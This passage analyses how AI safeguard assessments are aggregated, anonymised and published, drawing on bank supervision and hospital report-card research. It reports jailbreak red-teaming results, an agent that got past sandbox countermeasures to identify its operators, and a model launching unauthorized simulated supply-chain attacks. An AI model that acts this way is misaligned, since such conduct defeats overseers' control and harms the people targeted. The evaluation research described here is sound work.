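Four of the five indicators rose or fell depending on which December figure a reader used. The share of bad loans rose from 2.7% to 3.0% because the change of sample added about 0.4 percentage points, while the banks that remained lowered it by about 0.1. That rise would have been especially easy to believe because people expected the pandemic to cause defaults. Return on equity fell sharply with either December figure.

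The EBA handled this well in its press release, EBA (2020), which compared March with the recalculated December figures and reported that bad loans had dipped slightly. But the dashboard's table of past results shows 2.7% and 3.0% in consecutive rows, so anyone who copies it without reading the notes gets the false trend.

Contributors can also leave for reasons unrelated to their performance. Norwegian banks dropped out of the EBA's figures after March 2021 because they had not yet adopted a new EU reporting framework, and the EBA noted this on the affected charts. An AI developer that switched from California's reporting rules to federal ones could also drop out of the state's figures.

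### Matched samples, chain-linking and published lists

A matched sample includes only contributors with data for both periods. For P, Q and R, the assessor would compare only P and Q across the two years, and report a fall from 9 to 8. AI assessors have to match by developer, because companies replace their models so often that few would appear in two yearly reports.

In its methodological guide, the EBA (2026) considers three ways to deal with a changing sample. An agency can recalculate the whole series whenever the sample changes, but this takes continual work and can introduce errors. It can keep two values for each period, one for the old sample and one for the new, which doubles the data but allows a fair comparison between neighbouring periods. Or it can set strict rules for entry and exit and document every change. The EBA takes this last approach for its data on large banks. A bank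 leaves the sample only after failing the entry criteria for three years in a row, so that banks near the threshold don't keep dropping in and out.

Chain-linking joins comparisons between neighbouring periods into a longer series. Suppose that after R leaves, P and Q recover to 10 and 8 hours in year three, and a newcomer joins with 3. The ordinary means for the three years are 8, 8 and 7. A chained index starts at 100 and compares each year with the one before, using only developers present in both. It falls to 89 in year two, because the mean for P and Q fell from 9 to 8, and returns to 100 in year three, because their mean rose back to 9. The ordinary mean therefore holds steady and then falls, while the index falls and then recovers.

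The index leaves out the newcomer's low score until the newcomer has a second result to compare it with. It also leaves out any change at R after year one. If R's safeguards had weakened so much that an expert could break them in an hour, and R left to avoid the result, the matched comparison would miss the worst decline in the group.

An assessor could therefore test R's public model without R's help. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on how much they disclose, contacted 23 companies, received reports from seven and prepared six more itself. For safeguards, outside testing would be less thorough than testing with the developer's cooperation, so the assessor would have to mark R's result as less comparable. Outside testing would still give R less reason to leave just before a bad result. Developers could also commit at the start to several rounds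 of testing, before any of them knows how it will score.

Publishing entries and exits reveals little more when the contributors are already known. The EBA publishes its list of banks, and its *Annex : Sample of banks* (2025) explains that the EBA no longer considers banks that have ceased activity or undergone a significant restructuring. An AI assessor that cannot name its contributors could at least say how many joined, stayed and left. Readers would then know that the unchanged mean of 8 comes from three developers in one year and two in the next.

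### How the remedies expose the leaver

If the assessor publishes a year-one mean of 8 for all three developers and 9 for the two that stayed, a reader can calculate that the one that left scored 6 (3 × 8 − 2 × 9). This is called differencing, and a list of entries and exits would identify that developer as R. Differencing also works on the two December figures for European banks. Anyone who knew that British banks held about a fifth of the loans could work out that their bad-loan ratio was roughly 1%. That did no harm because the dashboard gives figures by country anyway, but R may have agreed to testing only if its score stayed secret.

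Publishing the change without the stayers' year-one mean may not help. The year-two mean of 8 covers only P and Q, so if the assessor adds that their scores fell by an hour on average, readers can work out that their year-one mean was 9 and then calculate R's score as before. Publishing a chained index next to the ordinary means has the same flaw. To avoid it, the assessor would have to publish the index alone, and readers would not know whether a value of 89 stood for eight hours or eight minutes.

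The matched comparison can also reveal the stayers' scores to each other. P knows that its own score fell by an hour, so if the average fall for P and Q was an hour, P can work out that Q's score fell by an hour too. A comparison of two developers fails even the loosest rule on the number of contributors, and in frontier AI a matched sample could easily be that small.

Rounding protects R but quickly makes the trend uncertain. If the assessor rounds every mean to the nearest hour, R's score could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 8.5, and the fall among the stayers could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two hours. Outsiders learn less when several developers leave together, because the difference reveals only the leavers' average. Each leaver can still subtract its own score to work out the average of the others.

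With so few developers, the best option is probably to add the sentence "The average did not change, but both developers tested in both years did worse." This corrects the false impression and reveals only that R had scored below the others' average. The assessor should get permission for such a sentence before the first round of tests, because R has little reason to agree to it afterwards.

### What averages and extremes show about laggards

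Even if no developer joins or leaves, a single summary figure can hide one that lags behind the others. The table shows three imaginary groups of four developers with the same mean score, again measured in hours of expert effort.

| Group | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Similar developers | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 0.7 |
| One laggard | 10, 10, 10, 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 3.5 |
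| One leader | 14, 6, 6, 6 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3.5 |

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. It distinguishes the similar developers from the other two groups, but does not show whether a group contains a laggard or a leader, because it treats distances above and below the mean alike. The range (the maximum minus the minimum) does not show this either, since it is 8 in both the laggard's group and the leader's group. The median is worse, because it is 10 in the laggard's group and 6 in the leader's, so a reader who saw only medians would think the laggard's group was the safest.

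Only the minimum directly shows how weak the lowest-scoring developer is. But it is also that developer's exact score, so publishing it would disclose one company's result, though not its name. The minimum can also change when contributors join or leave. When R left, it rose from 6 to 7 although no developer had improved, and the range shrank from 4 to 2, which made the developers appear to be converging. The maximum fell from 10 to 9, which in this case correctly reflected a decline.

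Reporting only the highest score can make a whole industry look better than it is. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while the average for the 13 companies was 40.69. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36. Readers can see how far IBM is from the rest because the index names its companies, but they couldn't see this in an anonymous report that gave only the best score.

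Bank supervisors avoid much of this problem by publishing quartiles, the values that divide contributors into four equal groups. In March 2020 the average return on equity in the EBA's sample was 1.3%, but the lowest quarter of banks lost money, with returns of −3.2% or worse. The sample had 147 banks, so a quartile revealed little about any one of them. If there were only four AI developers, the lowest quarter would be a single company, and publishing the quartile could reveal its figure.

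The EBA's averages also give more weight to larger banks. Its methodological guide warns that this can hide small institutions. If an AI assessor weighted safeguard scores by number of users, a small developer with very poor safeguards would barely affect the result, although an attacker could use its model as easily as a popular one.

A statement about every contributor can avoid both problems. AISI reports that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, meaning attacks that work across many kinds of harmful request. Readers learn that even the strongest safeguards failed, without anyone being singled out. AISI also reports that every frontier model it now tests beats human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. This covers even the weakest of those models without giving any model's score.

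### The design of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*

AISI published the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025, and its charts do not label models or companies. The institute says it wants to show broad trends, not compare developers.

Many of its charts of AI capabilities have a stepped line that follows the best result so far, rising only when a model beats every earlier one. This is a sensible choice for dangerous capabilities, because a single model that can carry out a serious cyberattack matters however poor the others are. It also prevents the problems in the examples above, since the line doesn't move when a weak developer joins or leaves.

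However, a line that cannot fall will not show when a new model does worse than the last one or when the best model is withdrawn from the market. It also does not show whether ten models are close to the record or only one. Readers can easily mistake the best model for a typical one. The body of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the *best* models complete apprentice-level cyber tasks 50% of the time on average, but the report's executive summary and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* give the same figure for "models" in general.

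A line that tracks the best result so far can also rise through luck. If ten equally capable models would each succeed half the time in the long run, and each test had a standard error of 5 percentage points, the first result would average 50% but the best of the ten would average about 58%. The line would therefore tend to climb about eight points without any progress. Luck cannot explain the rise in apprentice-level cyber performance from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%, but it could account for a small step at the end of a line. The institute warns readers not to make too much of small differences.

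A change in contributors can still mislead readers if it affects the strongest developer. If that company stopped giving the institute access to its newest models, the line would go flat and progress would seem to have stalled. The institute could reduce this risk by stating how many developers and models it tested in each period. With more than 30 models in total, those counts would reveal very little about any one company.

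The charts place results by the date of a model's first release, even when the institute tested a later version, as it did for some models released before 2025. Suppose a company released a model in March and the institute tested an improved version from November. The chart would show the November version's performance in March. This makes early results look too good and later progress too slow, and the report says it may underestimate the pace of improvement for this reason. An advantage of using release dates is that if a developer gives access a year late, the model's result still appears at its release date, not as a sudden jump a year later.

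A line showing the best result so far would present safeguards poorly, because attackers can choose the weakest model. The report instead compares safeguards across unnamed models, types of harmful request and forms of access. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent models, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. The institute points out that safeguards can appear to improve quickly or hardly at all, depending on which models and kinds of misuse it tests. This composition effect is a good reason not to publish a single trend for safeguards.

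Readers cannot infer the strength of safeguards from the rising capability lines either. Using data from a public competition to attack AI systems, the institute found that a model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort companies put into them. A pool could therefore gain many highly capable models without its average safeguard score improving.

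AISI planned regular editions, but in October 2026 its homepage still linked to the first, with no sign of a second. Since that first edition, it has published results for individual, named models. In spring 2026 it reported on the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it later compared the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed ones. Naming the models lets readers see which ones are in a comparison and build their own matched samples.

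The institute would need to check a second edition of the pooled report against the first. If it added an older model that it had not tested before, a new step could appear in a part of the line that readers already had. Readers who compared the two editions would then learn the added model's score and release date.

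## Unnamed developers and how they can be identified

A reader can recognise a model from its release date and a score, even in a report that leaves out every name. A developer's protection depends on its anonymity set, meaning all the developers that the published description could fit. The term comes from computer security, where Pfitzmann and Hansen (2000) drew up a vocabulary for privacy. If an assessor writes that attacks on one developer's model succeeded 41% of the time, and eight developers could fit that description, the set has eight members.

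The set can be smaller for some readers than for others. A newspaper reader may have all eight candidates in mind. A rival that took part in the tests can rule itself out, and if it also knows that two companies refused to take part, only five candidates remain. Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that an observer forgets nothing, so the set for a given finding can shrink over time but cannot grow. A developer that first agrees to testing in 2027 does not enlarge the set for a finding from tests in 2026.

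Sweeney's *K-Anonymity* (2002) proposed a formal standard that depends only on the published data. A release has k-anonymity if every record in it is indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. For example, a table that gives the release quarter and type of access for each of eight unnamed models meets the standard for k = 2 if every combination of quarter and access in it appears at least twice. This can still fail to protect a developer, because a reader who recognises the two models that share a combination learns how they did if both did badly. The assessor also has to decide in advance which columns outsiders could look up, and may wrongly assume that they can't find out the scores.

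### Lasting and one-time pseudonyms

If an assessor only removes the names, a reader who sees that "one developer" failed a chemistry test and "one developer" failed a cyber test cannot tell whether it was the same one. Using a lasting pseudonym, such as "Red" in every table and every year, lets readers see that it was, and lets them compare the same developers over time even when others join or leave. But clues about Red also build up from table to table, and a reader who recognises Red once will know which results are that developer's, past and future.

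If a report gives each developer a new pseudonym in each table, readers can compare developers within a table but cannot track them across tables. Pfitzmann and Hansen point out that a pseudonym used only once protects its holder as well as having no name. They also warn that a pseudonym can itself carry information, as a sequence number does about when it was issued. Lettering models in order of release reveals that order in the same way, so assessors should assign the letters at random.

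### Studies of people, and how firms differ

Most evidence on re-identification concerns people. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) examined hospital data that American states shared without patients' names. Some of it still gave each patient's postal (ZIP) code, sex and date of birth. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the same details for 54,805 voters, along with their names, so anyone could match the two. Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that this combination was likely to be unique for 87.1% of the US population. With the month and year of birth instead of the full date, the figure fell to 3.7%, and with only the year, to 0.04%.

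Using the 2000 census, Golle found in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* that full birth dates singled out fewer people, 63%. To name those people, someone must also find a list of names to match them against. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that Sweeney later tried this with about 579 genome project volunteers who had given all three details, and named 241 of them (42%).

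Film ratings can identify people too. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, Netflix published roughly 100 million ratings by nearly 500,000 subscribers for a competition, with random numbers in place of usernames. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that someone who knew as few as two to eight of a subscriber's ratings could find that person's record, even if the dates were off by up to 14 days. They used public ratings on the Internet Movie Database to identify the records of known users. Because all of a subscriber's ratings carried the same random number, a match on a few films exposed that person's other ratings in the dataset.

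The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* objects that the famous cases all involved barely or very poorly anonymized data. It also notes that full birth date, ZIP code and sex allow over 3 billion combinations, roughly ten for every American. The objection is reasonable, and Sweeney's own figures for coarser birth dates support it, since a careful publisher could have protected most of those people.

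Frontier AI developers are much harder to protect this way because there are so few of them. Even twelve release months, two types of access and ten score ranges give 240 combinations, or 30 for each of eight developers. Readers also have better sources to match against, because companies announce their releases and publish documents about their safeguards. They can also repeat a public test on a public model, which they could not do with a stranger's hospital diagnosis.

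### From eight candidates to one

Suppose an assessor reports that an unnamed model, released in March and available only through its developer's servers, solved 62% of a public set of 100 security puzzles. Eight imaginary developers each released one model that year. The last column shows the score a reader would get by running the puzzles on each model.

| Developer | Release month | Access | Score in reader's test |
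|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | January | Hosted | 64% |
| 2 | March | Hosted | 61% |
| 3 | March | Downloadable | 60% |
| 4 | March | Hosted | 38% |
| 5 | March | Downloadable | 44% |
| 6 | May | Hosted | 62% |
| 7 | June | Downloadable | 35% |
| 8 | February | Downloadable | 55% |

The release month leaves Developers 2, 3, 4 and 5. Only 2 and 4 keep their models on their own servers, so the reader has to run the puzzles on just two models. Developer 2's scores 61% and Developer 4's scores 38%. Chance could easily explain a difference of one point from the published 62%, but could hardly explain one of 24 points, so the model is Developer 2's. On its own, the month, the type of access, or a score within three points of 62% would have left four candidates, and any two of these details together would have left at least two.

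A distinctive safeguard or product can identify a developer on its own. If only one company checks users' identities before its model answers advanced biology questions, an assessor who mentions such checks has in effect named the company. Sweeney gives a similar example of a 45-year-old patient in the records of a children's hospital. Thousands of people in the city may be that age, but hospital staff will remember the only one who was a patient there.

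Readers can also narrow the candidates if they know which developers took part. AISI has said publicly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the companies that have worked with it to test their most advanced models. That list is not enough to identify the developers in a given chart, because AISI also tests publicly available models.

A developer that took part can rule out its own results, as K did when it subtracted its own incidents from the total. In a comparison of two unnamed developers, each can identify the other's results if it knows that the other took part. In a comparison of four, two that share their results with each other have only two candidates left for each remaining result. An assessor could prevent this by not telling developers how their own models did, but then the developers couldn't fix the models' faults.

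### The colour names of 2024

The AI Security Institute's May 2024 post *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* gave five models the pseudonyms Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It used the same pseudonym for each model across its tests of cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous work and safeguards. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested their latest versions.

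Readers could therefore assemble a profile of each model. Green completed fewer than 10% of the shorter autonomous tasks and scored slightly below human experts in chemistry and biology. It complied with up to 28% of the institute's private harmful questions when nobody tried to bypass its safeguards. Yellow gave incomplete answers unusually often. Missing results also offered clues, because the institute said it had limited some tests to the most capable models, and only Purple, Green and Blue had results for autonomous tasks.

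The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) confirms that the models were publicly available and that the tests took place in April 2024. Many of the tests were also public, including 83 security challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and a standard set of harmful requests. An outsider could have run them on the models most likely to have been tested and compared the scores with the institute's. The institute had also just released Inspect, its testing software, which made the tests easier to reproduce.

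The match would not have been exact. The institute gave each model particular tools and three attempts at a security challenge, and a model can solve a challenge on one run and fail it on the next. If a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 83 challenges, the standard error of its score would be about 5.5 percentage points. A single score therefore might not have separated two similar models, though several scores together would have separated them better.

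Outsiders could not repeat the private tests, which included more than 600 chemistry and biology questions and the institute's own attacks on safeguards. But each model had the same colour in the public and private tests, so anyone who recognised a model from the public tests would also have learned its private results. Using different pseudonyms for the two sets of tests would have prevented this, but readers could not then have compared a model's public and private results.

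The institute also gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. From these, a developer could probably tell which colour stood for its model, leaving four others to identify. But identifying a rival's model would have revealed little new about its safeguards, because the institute had already reported in the post that, under its attacks, every model tested complied with almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

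Six months later, the AI Security Institute was publishing evaluations of single, named models. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists posts on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 that December. If a post that names a model and a chart that doesn't both show the same unusual score on the same private test, readers can infer which model is in the chart without running the test themselves.

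### "Model A" and "Model B"

In its December 2025 trends report, the AI Security Institute compared the safeguards of two leading systems, which it called only Model A and Model B. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers to requests about biological misuse. Finding one for Model A took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness was enough. Model B required a new attack, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

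The report also gives release details for the two models, which came out six months apart between 2024 and 2025. That interval can rule out most pairs of candidate models. If 12 candidates had come out at a rate of one a month, they would form 66 possible pairs, only six of them six months apart. The developer of Model A would find it even easier to identify the other model. If the institute had told it about the 10-minute jailbreak, it could recognise its own model, count forward six months from its release and see which rivals had released a model then.

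The UK government press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time needed rose "between model generations". The report does not say that one company made both models, but a reader might infer this and narrow the field further.

Readers could also search for the weakness found in Model A, because other people may have written about which models have it. Identifying a model by repeating the test is less reliable for safeguards than for capabilities. The institute sometimes tested versions whose safeguards differed from the public ones, and it helps companies fix the weaknesses it finds, so a model that took 10 minutes to break in the test could take hours by the time a reader tries.

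Some clues may mislead readers. Just before the comparison, the report names safeguards from two companies as examples of recent progress. It does not connect either company with Model A or Model B, but readers may do so anyway and blame or credit the wrong company. The report also uses the labels Model A, Model B and Model C in a chart about persuasion, without saying whether A and B are the same models as in the safeguards comparison. An assessor can avoid this ambiguity by using different labels or stating which parts of the report each label covers.

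The comparison had to state the type of request, because safeguards against biological misuse are often stronger than others and the result would have been misleading without it. The exact interval between the releases was less important. "Released within a year of each other" would have fit all 66 pairs in the example and still shown how far apart two fairly recent models were.

### When leaving out the name works

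In the eight-developer example, the assessor could say "in the first half of the year" instead of "in March". Readers could then use the type of access and the score to narrow the list to Developers 1, 2 and 6. If the puzzles were also private, readers could not check the scores and would have four candidates. Leaving out the type of access as well would make all eight candidates again. None of these changes would alter the finding that one model solved 62% of the puzzles, though readers would lose information about when it came out and who could download it.

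A private test protects a developer's anonymity only while its results stay private. If companies publish their own scores on it, or the assessor names some models elsewhere, readers can compare the named scores with the unnamed ones. The best protection is a private test combined with coarse dates and several candidates that could plausibly have produced the same result.

The number of candidates can overstate the protection, because readers may suspect one far more than the rest. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

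H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability a reader gives to candidate i. Eight equally likely developers give an entropy of 3 bits. If the reader thinks one developer is 93% likely and gives the other seven 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.56 bits, equivalent to about one and a half equally likely candidates. Readers can easily become this suspicious of a developer already known for weak safeguards, whether or not the finding is about its model.

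Searching for clues is also becoming easier to automate. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had placed an open-source AI agent in a sealed test environment on its own systems. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Before publishing a finding about an unnamed developer, an assessor could ask a similar agent, and a colleague who does not know the names, to identify the developer from the draft. If either succeeds, their reasoning will show which details to make vaguer or remove.

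## Arguments and evidence for naming developers or leaving them unnamed

An assessor that can keep a developer's identity secret still has to decide whether it should. In the example of the four developers, attackers got past the safeguards of A, B and C in 4–6% of attempts and past D's in 41%. The three main arguments for naming D are that someone has to be accountable for the 41%, that D will do more about it if its reputation is at stake, and that A, B and C should not share the blame. The three main arguments against are that developers will stop cooperating, that they will work on their scores instead of on safety, and that fear of lawsuits will make them less candid.

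### Someone to answer for the result

If the report blames only "one developer", a legislator doesn't know whom to summon and a company choosing a chatbot doesn't know which one to avoid. All four developers can still say they take safeguards seriously. D is also the right party to ask, because weak safeguards are largely a matter of choice. The AI Security Institute points to both the effort a company puts into safeguards and the company's decisions about which systems get the best defences.

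D could instead answer to a government in private. That works well if the government can order D to fix or withdraw the model. The British institute has no such power, but the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* says that the institute's findings help developers strengthen their safeguards. Private feedback may therefore be enough for a developer that wants to improve. If D doesn't want to, nobody else can make it improve, and its customers don't know that they should ask it to.

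### Reputation and the Wisconsin hospitals

The best evidence that reputation changes conduct comes from an experiment with hospitals. In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of Wisconsin employers that buys health care jointly, published a report rating deaths and complications at 24 named hospitals as better than expected, as expected or worse. In *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. They dropped seven hospitals with inadequate data and surveyed the rest about nine months later.

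| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Efforts to improve maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Efforts to improve cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Low scorers in maternity care working to reduce bleeding after delivery | 88% | 27% | 9% |

The hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own results as the named ones did, so a lack of information can't easily explain the difference between 88% and 27%. But the researchers did not choose the 24 named hospitals at random. Those hospitals had dealt with the Alliance before and may already have been more responsive to it. The hospitals also reported their own efforts and may have exaggerated them.

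Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, checked actual results two years after publication. Of the eight named hospitals that had started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score. Two-thirds of the low scorers that received private reports had not improved their rating, and neither had almost two-thirds of those that received no report.

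A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size, was less favourable to naming. Hospitals with private reports improved more than those with none, and about as much as the named ones. The named hospitals improved more than those with private reports only when the researchers left out one large hospital, the only named one whose rating had fallen. This is weak support for naming, because they removed an inconvenient case after seeing the results. The analysis suggests that private reports can help too, whereas Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) concludes from other research that report cards improve quality only when they are public.

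Hibbard and colleagues studied 2,234 hospital stays and found no shift of patients from the low-rated hospitals named in the report to the high-rated ones. The low scorers seem to have acted to protect their public image, which would also matter to an AI company trying to hire researchers or win government contracts. The Alliance had made the report hard to ignore by putting the best hospitals at the top and the worst at the bottom, and by including a copy in the Madison newspaper. Naming D in a table on page 90 would probably have less effect.

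### Pooled blame and unraveling

The 14% average makes D look better and A look worse than their own results would, so A gets no reward for what it spent on better safeguards. Opponents of naming can reply that A is free to publish its own result. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how voluntary disclosures of this kind can end up revealing everyone's results, a process called unraveling.

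Suppose an anonymous report lists the scores of four developers' safeguards as 90, 70, 50 and 30 out of 100. Readers don't know which score belongs to which developer, so they assume the average, 60, for each. The developers that scored 90 and 70 therefore gain by publishing their scores. The two that are still silent now average 40, so the one that scored 50 also gains by publishing, which reveals that the last developer scored 30.

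Unraveling can stop early if publishing also harms the developer. Suppose the harm, perhaps from legal fees or lost secrets, is as bad as losing 15 points. The developer with 90 still publishes. The other three average 50, so the developer with 70 gains 20 points by publishing and also publishes. The last two average 40, so the developer with 50 would gain only 10 points. It stays silent, and readers cannot distinguish it from the developer with 30.

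It can also stop if readers don't know whether a silent developer has a score to hide. Suppose there are many developers, spread evenly over the four scores, and only half have taken the test. If those that scored 90 or 70 publish, the silent ones, most of them untested, average about 53. A tested developer that scored 50 then looks slightly better by staying silent. Chinese companies are in a similar position. So few of their models have published safety results that a company with none hardly stands out.

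Readers also have to be able to check a published score, or the developer that scored 30 could claim 90. They have to notice when a score is missing, and many customers won't. The developers must also be free to publish their scores, which a strict confidentiality agreement with the assessor would prevent.

An assessor that promises anonymity should therefore let each developer publish its own full result, and offer to confirm it. A could then get credit for its 4% without the assessor naming anyone. The assessor should tell D about this before D agrees to the tests, because if A, B and C all publish, readers will know that the missing result is D's.

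### Named grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts grade nine named AI companies on 37 indicators, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic received the best overall grade in the summer 2026 edition, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Most of the evidence was public, so the institute did not need the companies' permission. It also sent them a 35-question survey and named the four that did not answer: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI.

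The five companies that answered the survey also had the five highest overall scores. They averaged 1.83 on a scale where a C is 2, and the other four averaged 0.58. This looks like unraveling that stopped partway, but the grading method accounts for some of the pattern, because answering the survey is itself one of the indicators and the answers give the experts more to credit. The lowest-scoring company that answered also barely outscored the highest-scoring one that didn't, 0.88 to 0.87.

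The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company that tests thoroughly in private may therefore get the same grade as one that barely tests. An assessor with confidential evidence could correct that mistake, but only by naming the company. Otherwise, the public will have to rely on named rankings from assessors with less information.

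The index does not show whether public grades improve AI companies' behaviour. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous limits. There is no ungraded comparison group like the one in Wisconsin, so nobody can tell what these companies would have done without public grades.

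### Whether developers would stop cooperating

If taking part is voluntary, a developer can refuse the next test after a bad named result. xAI received a grade of D in the index's previous edition and then, for the first time since the first edition, did not answer the survey. The grade may have discouraged it, but companies leave surveys unanswered for many other reasons.

Naming developers is riskier for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), because it relies on them for special access. Its 2025 trends report left models unnamed, but AISI named three OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The summary in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2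 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the models were tested with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not describe the versions on public sale.

The institute had been naming models in individual evaluations since 2024, so this was not a sudden change of policy. It seems to name models when it reports what particular ones can do, and to omit names when it compares safeguards across companies. Developers may find the first kind of report easier to accept, since impressive cyber skills can help sell a model.

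But the institute has also published unflattering findings about named models. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two months later it published the Zero Energy results for the same model. OpenAI appears to have kept cooperating after being named, since an outsider can rarely switch off a model's safeguards without the developer's help. A smaller company with a worse result might react differently.

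Naming only one company creates another problem. Until the institute tests other companies' models, which it expects to do, readers can't tell whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or were just the first given this test.

### Named results in bank stress tests

Large American banks cannot refuse their supervisors' tests. In 2009, during the financial crisis, regulators tested whether the 19 largest bank holding companies could survive a deeper recession. In late April, Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, wrote that regulators planned to give the banks their results privately, ask them to keep the results confidential and publish about ten days later, but had not decided how much to publish. Hennessey, a former White House economic adviser, favoured publication because he thought a panic was much less likely than a calm, somewhat better-informed market.

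On 7 May the regulators published results for all 19 banks by name. Ten had to raise about $75 billion between them, and no general bank run followed. The government had promised capital to any bank that could not raise enough privately, so even the weakest had a way to recover. D would need a similar way to recover, including at least enough time to repair its safeguards.

In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, the economists Goldstein and Sapra (2013) conclude that publishing the results is beneficial overall because it promotes financial stability, but they identify four drawbacks. Publication can interfere with how banks lend to each other and share risks, push banks into worse decisions, and make markets overreact to bad news. It can also give traders less reason to gather their own information, which supervisors would otherwise learn from by watching prices.

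The last drawback could arise in AI too, if independent researchers stopped testing models that already had an official score. Overreaction is less of a worry with AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Avoiding the slippery slope toward a bank run* describes the fear that publishing results could start a run. Frightened depositors can bring down even a sound bank, but D's safeguards don't get weaker when its customers leave. Naming D could still attract attackers.

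In 2020 the Federal Reserve planned to withhold individual banks' results from a special test of how they would cope with the pandemic. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti, in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows*, argued that disclosure was the main point of the tests and that withholding results would weaken their credibility. The Fed went ahead anyway, reporting that several banks would come close to minimum capital levels in the worse scenarios without naming them. It also suspended share buybacks at all the large banks for the next quarter. The Fed knew each bank's results, so secrecy did not force it to treat them alike, but outsiders could not judge whether any particular bank deserved the restriction.

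Supervisors keep the results of routine bank examinations confidential. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* explains that publishing them could make it harder for a supervisor to collect information. Even with legal powers, an examiner depends partly on bankers to volunteer problems. An AI assessor that tests a public model does not need the developer to volunteer anything. It can therefore name the developer with much less risk of losing evidence than if it had learned of the problem in a confidential conversation.

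### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Death rates among New York's bypass patients fell, and several studies attributed the fall to publication. But surgeons could also improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients, and in one survey 63% of heart surgeons said they had become more selective because of the published rates.

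*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. Hospitals have little control over which of these patients they admit, because heart attacks are emergencies. The study covered about 1.77 million patients from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

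Report cards raised the share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. Healthier patients accounted for the whole increase. Among sicker patients, meaning those hospitalized in the year before their heart attack, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 points, from 9.4%. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis and did not change significantly in the other.

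One benefit was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which probably treat them better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. When they looked only at people who had surgery, as earlier studies had, the report cards seemed to have saved lives, but this was because the mix of patients having surgery had changed.

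An AI developer could manage its figures in similar ways. It could submit a specially protected version of its model, train its model against expected attacks, or classify fewer events as safety incidents. The assessor can prevent some of this by testing the version that customers use and keeping its attacks secret. According to Chicago Booth's *Bank stress tests*, Goldstein and Sapra similarly advised the Federal Reserve to keep the test models secret so that banks do not "study to the test".

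Incident counts are much easier to manipulate than an assessor's test results because the developer decides what to count. They also make a developer look worse for having more users, or users with riskier work, much as raw death rates make a surgeon look worse for taking difficult cases. An assessor therefore has a much stronger case for naming a developer based on the assessor's own tests than on incidents the developer reported.

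### Legal exposure and aviation reports

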